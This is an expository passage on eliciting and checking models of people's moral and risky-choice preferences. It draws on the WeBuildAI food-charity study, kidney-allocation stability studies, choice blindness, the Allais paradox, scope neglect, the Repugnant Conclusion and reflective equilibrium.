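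In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked staff, volunteers, donors and recipients to build models of where they thought donations should go. Twenty-three people started and 15 completed all the individual sessions. Each began by comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program learned from the answers how much weight each person gave each feature. In the next session, participants wrote their own rules by awarding points for the same features, tried the rules on a few comparisons and adjusted them. Thirteen of them then compared another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain the learned model.

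Finally, the participants had to say which of their two models represented them better. Each participant first answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then presented the models as "Model X" and "Model Y", drew both as graphs in the same style, and went through every comparison on which the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's. The researcher revealed which model was which only after the participant had chosen.

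Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. If all fifteen had chosen at random, ten or more would have picked the learned model about 15 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that one method is better than the other. The choice as described did not let people answer "neither". Many of those who preferred the learned model said it reflected their current thinking because they had built it last.

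Among the 14 people with complete answers, the learned model matched 83 per cent of the new comparisons on average and the written rules matched 78 per cent. The learned model predicted better for ten people, the rules predicted better for three, and the two tied for one. The participants had just looked through each model's errors, so we would expect accuracy to influence their choice.

The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his rules to his learned model, even though the model had matched 45 of his 50 answers and the rules only 38. He thought that a policy should follow from principles, and he trusted neither his answers to individual cases nor a model built from them. If he was right to distrust those answers, some of the learned model's extra matches reproduced answers he would have taken back, yet a test of prediction would have counted them all as successes.

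The other four who chose their rules objected to something specific in the learned model, such as giving more and more points to larger organisations when the person didn't think size should count that way.

Building the models also changed what people thought. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter, and then used the new comparisons to test that decision. Lee and colleagues wanted to encourage people to revise their principles and particular judgements in light of each other until they fit, which philosophers call working towards reflective equilibrium.

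One staff member's learned model differed from the rules she wrote herself. Comparing pairs of recipients made her think about daily operations, so the learned model emphasised travel time. When she wrote rules, she thought about fairness and gave more points for poverty and low income. She liked the rules as a way of pushing herself, but chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The model she chose may describe her job better than it describes her values.

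The staff had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied a good deal, and one gave the recipients' needs as much weight as the driving. One staff member wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained.

Lee and colleagues then let all 23 learned or written models vote on 1,760 past donations. The combined program spread the food more evenly than the staff had, sent more of it to poorer areas, and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. This was a simulation that included only some of the practical limits staff work under, but the results are what we would expect if the people involved had values that the charity's records did not reflect.

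### The same dilemma on another day

Most researchers build the model for an endorsement test from answers that people gave on a single occasion. Several groups have studied whether such answers stay the same over time, using decisions about who should get a kidney.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and colleagues proposed using public judgements in kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They asked people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that would produce the same number of transplants.

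Later studies fit a version of the model in which each feature has a weight:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_j \beta_j\,(A_j - B_j)$$

Here $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the two patients' values for feature $j$, and $\beta_j$ is its weight. Suppose a person gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 0.8 for each dependent. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 years and has one. A leads by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points, so the model predicts that this person will choose A 55 per cent of the time. Under the model, her answer in a case this close will often change from one day to the next.

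In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers to the same question. They showed participants 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The two studies analysed responses from 19 and 52 people.

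When one patient had a clear advantage, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. In the second study, they gave it 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three dilemmas that divided the participants. If someone gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of their answers to the same dilemma will differ about 24 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six repeated dilemmas the same way every time.

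Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain this. After each choice in the second study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back, which they did less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. On one dilemma, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 when they made it. Answers were least stable when the weights fitted to each participant gave the two patients nearly equal scores, as the formula predicts.

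Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. For comparison, they simulated a participant who applies one fixed list of rules without error. Models trained on different sessions of this participant's answers agreed on 89 per cent of pairs.

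The gap between a person and her earlier self isn't quite comparable with the gap between strangers, though the two look close. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each, so estimation error lowered the agreement between models of the same person more. Boerstler and colleagues conclude from the shortfall from 89 per cent that people changed how they decide, but the shortfall doesn't prove this. The imaginary chooser behind that figure always picks the higher-scoring patient, so someone with constant weights who sometimes picks the lower-scoring one would also fall short of it.

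Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two possibilities in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, of 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the dilemma. About a third were relatively stable both in their answers and in the models fitted to each session. For them, and for a smaller group whose models changed more, the models became simpler over time and relied on fewer features.

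These people may have got tired and looked only at what mattered most, in which case a developer should use their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered most, in which case the late answers are the ones to use. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices can't show which happened, and they call for data on people's reasons. Another large group was unstable on both measures, and some of its members may have been choosing at random. Neural networks trained on this group's answers had error rates about 16 points higher than networks trained on the stable group's, and they mostly got worse as more questions passed after training.

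*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking the same people repeatedly, which should help to separate deeply held views from fleeting ones. Averaging a participant's answers over many days would cancel out the effect of moods, but if she had changed her mind after careful thought, it would also mix her new opinion with her old one. A researcher could instead show her the models learned from her first and last sessions and ask, preferably on more than one day, which she stands by.

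### What a weighted sum leaves out

A person may also reject a model of their preferences because it has the wrong form. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that decides who gets a kidney, and to explain their choices aloud.

Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise did not give every unit of a feature the same weight. One cared a great deal whether a patient had a child, but did not want to weigh the suffering of one child against that of two. If having any dependents is worth 1 point to her, the first child adds 1 and the second adds nothing. A weighted sum has to give each child the same number of points, so 1 is too many for the second child, while 0.5 is too few for the first and still too many for the second.

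Other interviewees ranked the features and looked at the next one only if the patients were close on the first. Some ignored small differences altogether. Two people counted dependents only if the dependents were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. In a simple weighted sum, the value of one feature can't depend on another in this way.

Four people changed their minds about a feature while discussing it. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then noticed that they were treating the hours as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgements. One interviewee, who eventually chose a patient, added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," but the data used to fit a model would contain only the choice.

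Near the end of the interviews, the interviewers described five ways of deciding, from following one's gut to adding up weighted features, and asked how well each matched what the person had been doing. Many chose the weighted features, though they couldn't give precise weights. Some of them had just explained their choices with thresholds and exceptions. Keswani and colleagues noticed that people often confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend, so we can't tell from their agreement which of the two they were endorsing.

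The models that people can most easily endorse or reject are also the most likely to be too simple. Given enough answers, a neural network could represent thresholds and exceptions in a person's preferences, but nobody could draw it as a simple graph and ask her whether it was right. She could inspect its outputs on particular cases or read someone else's summary, which might leave out the part she would object to.

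### How easily people say yes

Two lines of psychological research give reasons to be careful about accepting a participant's answer when she studies her graph, looks at a few examples and says that the model has her exactly right.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other one. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only about 13 per cent of these trials, or about a quarter if those who claimed afterwards to have noticed are included. Most of the others explained a choice they hadn't made, including one who praised the earrings of the woman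 in the swapped photograph, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

The researchers call this choice blindness. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether it also occurs with moral opinions, where it might be more surprising than in a choice between two strangers' faces. In the study, 160 people rated statements on a clipboard survey, from complete disagreement to complete agreement. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor everyone's email might now appear to have agreed that they should. When asked to read out and discuss their answers, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

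An endorsement test resembles this situation because participants hear that the model came from their own answers, and they have good reason to believe it. Lee and colleagues truthfully told each participant that both models were their own creation. Someone who believes this may look for ways the model makes sense and find them.

People also accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each a sketch, supposedly of that student's character. The sketches were all identical and came mostly from an astrology book. On average, the students rated their accuracy 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

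Forer's sketch described traits that most people recognise in themselves, such as being self-critical, so the students may have been right that it fitted them. They were wrong to treat the fit as evidence that the test had revealed something about them. Similarly, most of the 20 interviewees would probably approve of a kidney model that favours patients with longer to live, makes some allowance for children and occasionally prioritises someone who has waited a long time, even though they disagreed about whom to save.

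Both effects push people towards agreeing that the model has them right, so disagreement is usually more informative than agreement. Neither effect would lead a volunteer to complain that her model gives too many points to large organisations. She has to find that fault herself, and a researcher can check whether the model has it.

### Models that people ought to reject

To judge how strongly people's agreement shows that a model has their preferences right, a researcher has to show them some wrong models too and measure how often they agree with those.

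The wrong model could be another participant's, an average of everybody's, or the participant's own with one weight deliberately changed. The participant sees her real model and the wrong one in random order, drawn in the same style, and says whether each one represents her. Neither she nor the person asking should know which is which. Lee and colleagues hid which method produced each model, but both models were the participant's own, so her choice could not show whether she would have rejected a stranger's.

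Suppose, with invented figures, that people respond as follows:

| Model shown | People who accept it (%) | Factor by which a yes to one's own model favours it over this one |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 90 | |
| The average of everyone's | 80 | 1.1 |
| Another participant's | 45 | 2 |
| Their own with the weight for dependents reversed | 30 | 3 |

The last column divides the acceptance rate in the first row by the rate for the alternative. A yes from the person would triple the odds that the model has the right sign for dependents rather than the opposite one. It would be almost no help in telling whether the model describes this person or people in general, which is what a developer who wanted to personalise a system would most need to know. It would be a different problem if only 30 per cent of people accepted their own model.

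The researcher should choose examples as carefully as models, picking pairs on which the models differ. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, two people's models agreed on 73 per cent of pairs of patients on average. At that rate, two models would agree on all of five random pairs about a fifth of the time, and a participant who saw only those five could not tell the models apart.

A planted error can also test the person's attention. Before showing her the model, the researcher could read back ten of her earlier answers, with two of them reversed. If she defends the reversed answers, her approval of the model is weak evidence that it describes her preferences correctly.

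Asking people whether a model describes them correctly can change the preferences the check is meant to protect. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people who had been tricked into believing they had chosen a face became more likely to choose it later. An endorsement test may have a similar effect even without deception, if a participant comes to see herself as someone who puts years of life first because a graph showed that result. Having participants write down their reasons and weights before they see any model would at least keep a record of their earlier views.

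### Certifying agreement with a few questions

A developer could also check the model on a few comparisons instead of asking the person for an overall verdict. The comparisons would have to be chosen so that any model that agrees with her on them must agree with her everywhere. Daniel Brown and colleagues studied when this is possible in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021). They compare this short examination, which a human could give to any machine, to a driving test.

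The simplest case assumes that the person's reward for an outcome $x$ is a weighted sum of known features, $R(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. If she prefers A to B, then

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big) > 0$$

This inequality splits the space of possible weights in half and rules out one side. Each further preference can rule out more, until only a narrow region remains. Any model with weights in that region is consistent with all her answers.

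Take a volunteer who cares about only two things, a recipient's need, measured in points, and the minutes of driving. Let $w_1$ be the value of a point of need and $w_2$ the cost of a minute. She would drive 10 minutes further to reach a recipient with one more point of need, but not 30 minutes further:

$$w_1 - 10\,w_2 > 0 \qquad\qquad 30\,w_2 - w_1 > 0$$

So a point of need is worth between 10 and 30 minutes to her. On a graph with $w_1$ on one axis and $w_2$ on the other, each answer rules out the weights on one side of a line through the origin, and the remaining weights form a wedge. Together, the two inequalities also force both weights to be positive, so a model that rewards long drives or penalizes helping the needy gets at least one of the questions wrong.

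Her answer to the first question also settles whether she would drive 5 minutes further for a point of need, and her answer to the second settles whether she would drive 40, so neither needs asking. If no real donation trades a point of need for between 10 and 30 minutes, these two questions are enough to establish agreement on every donation. If some donations do, the test also needs a question about a 20-minute detour, because a model that values the point at 15 minutes and one that values it at 25 both pass the first two questions but differ on that one. With more features the geometry is harder to draw but works the same way, and a computer can discard the questions whose answers follow from the others.

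Brown and colleagues prove their exact results for rational agents whose rewards have this form. The kidney studies give fairly concrete examples of how these assumptions fail for people.

The test treats every answer as correct. A person who gives her settled answer to each question 86 per cent of the time will get through a ten-question test without a wrong answer only about 22 per cent of the time, and a single wrong answer can exclude the true weights. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise her chance of getting all ten right to about 80 per cent, if her errors are independent and she has a settled answer to each question. But the most useful questions, the ones that would keep the test short, lie close to the boundary between her choosing A and choosing B, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were least stable on such close calls.

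The certificate also assumes that a weighted sum can represent the person's preferences. If she counts the first child but not the second, or considers dependents only when the patients would gain about the same number of years, there may be no set of weights that fits all her answers, or a set may fit the ten she gave and get the eleventh wrong. Even a perfect result certifies only that the model agrees with her answers, so the pantry director, who didn't trust his own answers to individual cases, would have had no reason to accept it.

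Finally, a test can only cover the features that someone has listed. One staff member at 412 Food Rescue was glad that a human dispatcher would still make the final decision, because a dispatcher might know that the people at a certain place love peaches and bake pies with them. A test that asks only about need and driving time would not reveal her disagreement with the model about the peaches.

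## When formal principles of choice conflict with intuition

The pantry director trusted his principles more than his answers to particular cases. Many people would do the opposite, and anyone who models their preferences has to decide what to do when a choice those people want to make violates a principle they accept. Economists and psychologists have studied one such conflict since 1952, using two questions about imaginary lotteries.

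### The Allais paradox

The first question is a choice between 1A and 1B, and the second is a choice between 2A and 2B. The table gives the chance of each dollar prize.

| Option | 5 million | 1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 2A | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 2B | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the questions, with prizes in francs. The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) reports that over half of the people Allais asked chose 1A and 2B, as did about a third of the blogger's students. Both choices are easy to understand. In the first question, a bigger prize doesn't seem worth even a small risk of winning nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are almost the same, so people choose the bigger prize.

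Together, though, the two choices violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. According to this theory, a rational person has a number for each outcome, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. We can set the utility of nothing at 0 and of 1 million at 1, because the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Let $v$ be the utility of 5 million. Then

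$$\text{1A over 1B:}\quad 1 > 0.10\,v + 0.89, \quad\text{so}\quad v < 1.1$$

$$\text{2B over 2A:}\quad 0.10\,v > 0.11, \quad\text{so}\quad v > 1.1$$

No value of $v$ satisfies both conditions. Caution alone doesn't cause the conflict, since a very cautious person for whom 5 million is worth only 1.05 can consistently choose 1A and 2A.

Expected utility theory follows from a few axioms about preferences, and Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, explains that the conflict comes from the independence axiom. If you prefer lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, independence requires you to prefer a 50 per cent chance of $p$ to a 50 per cent chance of $q$, as long as the other 50 per cent gives you the same thing either way. The same holds for any other percentage. In Allais's first question, both options include an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, and removing that chance from both gives the second question.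 Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, says that removing it should not affect preference, and so calls the usual reversal non-normative, meaning that it departs from how people ought to choose.

### How Savage changed his mind

Allais put his questions to the American statistician Leonard Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Savage had just presented his own version of expected utility theory, and his answers contradicted it. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct how Savage later revised his answers in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

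Savage imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With the prizes used above (his were half as large), it looks like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1B | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| 2A | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
| 2B | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, his choice makes no difference in either question. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where both questions offer a choice between 1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million. He found he preferred the certain million, so he kept 1A and switched from 2B to 2A. He was still drawn to his original answers, but concluded that he had "corrected an error".

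Savage relied on what he called the sure-thing principle. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would. Under the principle, he should buy it without waiting for the result.

Savage also compared his mistake to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. He may feel as embarrassed as Savage did at overlooking a small amount because it was part of a much larger one.

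Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage looked at the lotteries in a new way, consulted his own taste and found a preference that conflicted with his earlier one, without starting from the premise that rationality required him to change. Somebody with a different taste could use the same table and decide that 5 million at ten chances in eleven is better. She would keep 2B and change 1A to 1B. The table shows that the usual pair of choices violates the principle, but not which of the two to give up.

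Defenders of the usual pair can also say that the table leaves something out. Ticket 1 pays nothing under both 1B and 2B, but under 1B the loser has turned down a certain million, and may regret it for the rest of her life. Suppose that outcome has a utility of $-r$ instead of 0. The first choice then requires only

$$v < 1.1 + 0.1\,r$$

If $r = 2$, any value of $v$ between 1.1 and 1.3 makes both choices consistent with expected utility. But this defence could justify almost anything. If an engineer may add a feeling to any outcome whenever the choices require it, every pair of choices becomes rational, much as the greedy planner was consistent with whatever the smoker did. The engineer therefore needs separate evidence that people expect this regret.

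### What people do when they see the conflict

Savage was defending his own theory when he changed his answers, so later researchers tested whether other people would also change theirs. *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (MacCrimmon, 1968) studied several axioms, including one close to independence. As Mongin describes the experiment, business people chose between lotteries and then read two written answers, supposedly from earlier participants. One answer followed the axiom and gave a reason for it, while the other gave Allais's choices and defended them by the value of certainty. The participants wrote down which answer they preferred and why, repeated the process twice with small changes, and then discussed it face to face with the experimenter.

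More people agreed with the axiom by the interview stage. Mongin objects that an explanation from the experimenter could easily have persuaded them. He also notes that MacCrimmon doesn't report how many of those who changed their minds had made their choices and reasons consistent.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked participants to choose again instead of interviewing them. After reading the arguments, 17 of the 29 participants still chose as Allais expected. The researchers then asked a new group to rate the arguments before choosing. This group tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but mostly chose in line with expected utility. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results and drew no overall conclusion.

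Those experiments used imaginary prizes and small samples, but a rerun of the first with 147 students and real money gave a similar result. At first, 60 students (about 41 per cent) violated the principle. Each student then read an argument against their own choice. Afterwards, 32 of the 60 obeyed the principle, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now violated it, so the number of violators rose only to 61. The arguments did make the violations more uniform, since 50 of those 61 students followed Allais's pattern.

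Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, about six axioms in general terms, using coloured circles to represent lotteries. They did not present arguments for particular answers. For each axiom, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Participants also considered six control rules that were the opposite of the axioms, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. They accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the control rules about 10 per cent of the time. They accepted independence 83 per cent of the time and its control rule 14 per cent of the time.

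Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to produce as many violations as possible. Three-quarters of those who had accepted independence violated it at least once. Overall, people who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as people who hadn't.

Finally, participants saw each axiom they had accepted next to the choices that violated it. They could drop the axiom, change the choices, do both or do neither. Across the six axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of the 468 violations, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

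The evidence for independence is weaker. The next table shows the results for independence and its opposite, including those from an online version with 500 participants. The percentages are shares of violations, because one person could commit several. The few remaining cases ended in some other inconsistency.

| Rule the participant had accepted | Violations | Left the conflict (%) | Dropped the rule (%) | Changed the choices (%) |
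|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38 | 28 | 24 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 |

Online, people who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it as often as people who had accepted independence. Hardly anyone has defended the opposite rule, so some of those who changed their choices were probably deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. Online participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning also changed their choices more often than they dropped independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. The strongest evidence that people want to follow independence is therefore that far more of them accepted it than accepted its opposite (75 per cent against 25 per cent even online).

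The researchers suggest that people sometimes left a conflict unresolved because they were tired. In the laboratory, people did this somewhat more often towards the end, though the difference could be due to chance. Some may also have seen the conflict clearly and still wanted both the rule and the exception.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people regard their violations of choice axioms as mistakes. Some ask about the axioms in the abstract, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and others confront people directly with their violations. The results so far suggest that the answer depends on the axiom and on how the experimenter explains it. Mongin proposes giving special weight to participants who have thought about a rule, accepted it and then kept to it, because their choices express a considered view.

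### What a learner should make of a violation

Suppose 80 per cent of a group choose 1A and 80 per cent choose 2B. A program assumes that they all maximise expected utility with some random noise, and applies the usual choice formula. In both questions, the cautious option leads the other by the same amount:

$$\text{1A} - \text{1B} \;=\; \text{2A} - \text{2B} \;=\; 0.11 - 0.10\,v$$

The program must therefore predict the same share of cautious choices in both questions, although the real shares are 80 and 20 per cent. Its best fit is 50 per cent for each, which it gets by setting $v$ to 1.1. According to the fitted model, 5 million is worth only a tenth more than 1 million and the group chose at random.

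An investment program that relied on this estimate would choose a guaranteed 1 million over a 90 per cent chance of 5 million, because 0.9 × 1.1 is slightly less than 1. Perhaps few people in the group would want that. The mistake would come from treating a stable pattern in their choices as noise.

Data from other choices might fix $v$, but the program would then classify either 1A or 2B as an error, depending on the value of $v$. Dietrich and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem. Someone chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. If she has a consistent ranking, at least one of these choices doesn't match it, but the choices alone can't show which one. To find out, a researcher would need evidence that something went wrong during a particular choice, for instance that the person misread an option.

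Economists face the same question when they advise governments. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that if someone wants to obey the independence axiom, a policymaker might make her better off by giving her an option that fits the axiom instead of the one she chose. In their experiment, people who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in about a third of violations. A program that always made this change would have overruled them in most of the other violations.

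A learner can still use a violation as a sign that it should ask the person about her choices. It could show her both choices in the form of Savage's table and let her change either choice, change the rule, or leave everything as it is.

### Paying to save birds

People give up some intuitions much more readily than others. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The groups' average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

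A bird was therefore worth 4 cents to the average person in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. Psychologists call this scope neglect, because people neglect the size of what they are paying for. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, however many birds there are, and offer an amount that reflects how the picture makes them feel.

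Hardly anyone who sees the three averages side by side would defend them. In surveys that ask the same person about several quantities, people usually offer more for the larger ones, but rarely in strict proportion. At 4 cents a bird, saving 200,000 birds would cost each respondent $8,000, which most people would refuse to pay and many could not afford. They accept that the number of birds matters without accepting that every bird must add the same amount.

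The study has well-known weaknesses. Desvousges and colleagues recruited people in shopping malls. Their questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of all the birds: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". The economist Michael Hanemann, who defended surveys of this kind, objected that people could reasonably have responded to these percentages, which all sound small. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species has little reason to pay more to prevent the largest of these losses than the smallest. Exxon paid for the research while it faced claims over the oil spill from its tanker Exxon Valdez, and it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. Richard Carson reviewed tests of scope neglect in 1997 and found that most did detect higher payments for larger benefits.

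Each person also saw only one of the numbers, so the three averages don't show that anybody thought 200,000 birds were worth no more than 2,000. The respondents had to price something they had never bought, and perhaps they offered what they usually give to a good cause. If a learner had data from only one of the groups, the problem would not show up.

### Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered the principle that one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Suppose 10 billion people have wonderful lives, each worth 100 units of welfare, for a total of 1,000 billion. Another 2,000 billion people have lives barely worth living, at 1 unit each. Their total is 2,000 billion, so the principle ranks the second population higher. It implies that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much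 larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

People who find this absurd can simply reject the principle of adding up welfare, but other principles lead to the same place. Michael Huemer gives an especially short argument in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), which builds on Parfit's own. With invented numbers, it starts like this:

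| World | People (billions) | Welfare of each | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A-plus | 10 and another 10 | 101 and 20 | 1,210 | 60.5 |
| B | 20 | 70 | 1,400 | 70 |

Moving from A to A-plus makes everyone in A slightly better off and adds people whose lives are worth living, which seems to be an improvement. Moving from A-plus to B also seems to be an improvement, because it keeps the population the same, raises total and average welfare, and removes the inequality. If B is better than A-plus and A-plus is better than A, then B is better than A. Each round of these two moves doubles the population and reduces welfare per person to 70 per cent of what it was. After thirteen rounds, about 82,000 billion people have slightly less than 1 unit of welfare each, and by the same reasoning their world is better than A.

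Many philosophers still reject the conclusion after checking every step. They have to give up one of the premises, and each option creates a problem. Judging worlds by their average welfare blocks the move to A-plus, but it also implies that if everyone alive is being tortured, adding people who suffer slightly less would make the world better. Under another proposal, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some critical level, say 25. Each of the new lives in A-plus, at 20, then counts as minus 5. Adding 26 such lives, all worth living, would count as minus 130, which is worse than adding one person in agony at minus 100, whose life would count as minus 125. A third option is to deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, which would make it hard to rank worlds at all.

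Others distrust the intuition. Nobody can picture 2,000 billion people, so perhaps we picture one dreary life instead, the same mistake we make with the birds. Some readers may also imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Torbjörn Tännsjö has argued that ordinary comfortable lives may not be far above that level. These explanations haven't persuaded everyone. Most people give up their answer about the birds when they see the numbers side by side, but many keep their judgement about the two worlds even after years of studying them.

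In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Stéphane Zuber and more than two dozen other philosophers and economists agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so researchers should stop requiring theories to avoid it. They agreed on this even though they disagreed about whether the conclusion is true. Proofs that no theory can satisfy every attractive condition at once had made the requirement harder to defend. Under their statement, researchers can still count the intuition against a theory, as long as they also count the drawbacks of avoiding the conclusion.

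### Reflective equilibrium

When a principle conflicts with an intuition, people can decide which to give up by working towards reflective equilibrium, as Lee and colleagues encouraged people at the food charity to do. Nelson Goodman described the method for rules of reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We give up a rule if it allows inferences we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

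A person starts with the judgements she is fairly sure of, leaving out those she made while frightened, rushed or likely to profit from the answer. She looks for principles that would explain them, and treats every judgement and principle as open to revision. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and then checks what else the revision affects. She continues until her principles and judgements agree, and starts again if a new case creates a conflict.

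In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), Norman Daniels added a third element. The person also has to consider what she knows about the world, including psychology and how societies work, and the best arguments for principles she doesn't hold. In the bird example, this would include evidence about how people form mental pictures. Daniels wanted at least some of this background to have support that didn't come from the same moral judgements, since otherwise it could hardly check them.

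One objection is that the procedure can lead to different conclusions. Three people could all choose 1A and 2B and find independence attractive. One changes 2B and so agrees with Savage, another changes 1A, and the third keeps both choices and gives up independence. All three are now consistent. Even the same person might reach different conclusions depending on which argument she heard first.

Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. Daniels hoped that the wider version would bring people closer together, because some disagreements would turn out to depend on facts that they could investigate. For a model of one person's preferences, it doesn't matter if her neighbour reaches a different equilibrium. If she could reach several herself, the model has no single right answer to match, but it is still wrong if it contradicts something they all share. All three people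 in the example would rather have 5 million than 1 million, so a model without that preference would be wrong about each of them.

Another objection is that the procedure may only make prejudices consistent. Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs fit together doesn't make them credible if they weren't already. Peter Singer had already suggested that many moral judgements are left over from abandoned religions, distorted views of sex or customs that once helped a group survive. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made a similar point about reasoning in 1980. Many gamblers think that heads is more likely after a run of tails, and on reflection they would accept a general rule saying so, even though both the judgement and the rule are wrong.

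Daniels's wider version helps with the gamblers, because they would also have to consider probability theory and the records of real coin tosses. It helps less with someone whose prejudices extend to her beliefs about history and biology, and who dismisses any evidence against them. Defenders of the method reply that its critics have no alternative. To call a judgement prejudiced, a critic has to rely on other judgements that she trusts more, which is what the method recommends.

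The objection about prejudice applies differently to a learned model of preferences. If a bigot reflects for a month and remains a bigot, a model that records her bigotry is accurate. Whether a machine should act on her bigotry is a separate question, and her own reflective equilibrium can't answer it for the people she despises.

Nielsen and Rehbeck used a small version of this procedure on their final screen, where people saw a rule next to their own choices and could revise either. In nearly half of the conflicts over independence, they revised neither. People often stop long before they reach the equilibrium that a patient person might reach.

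### What a conflict can reveal

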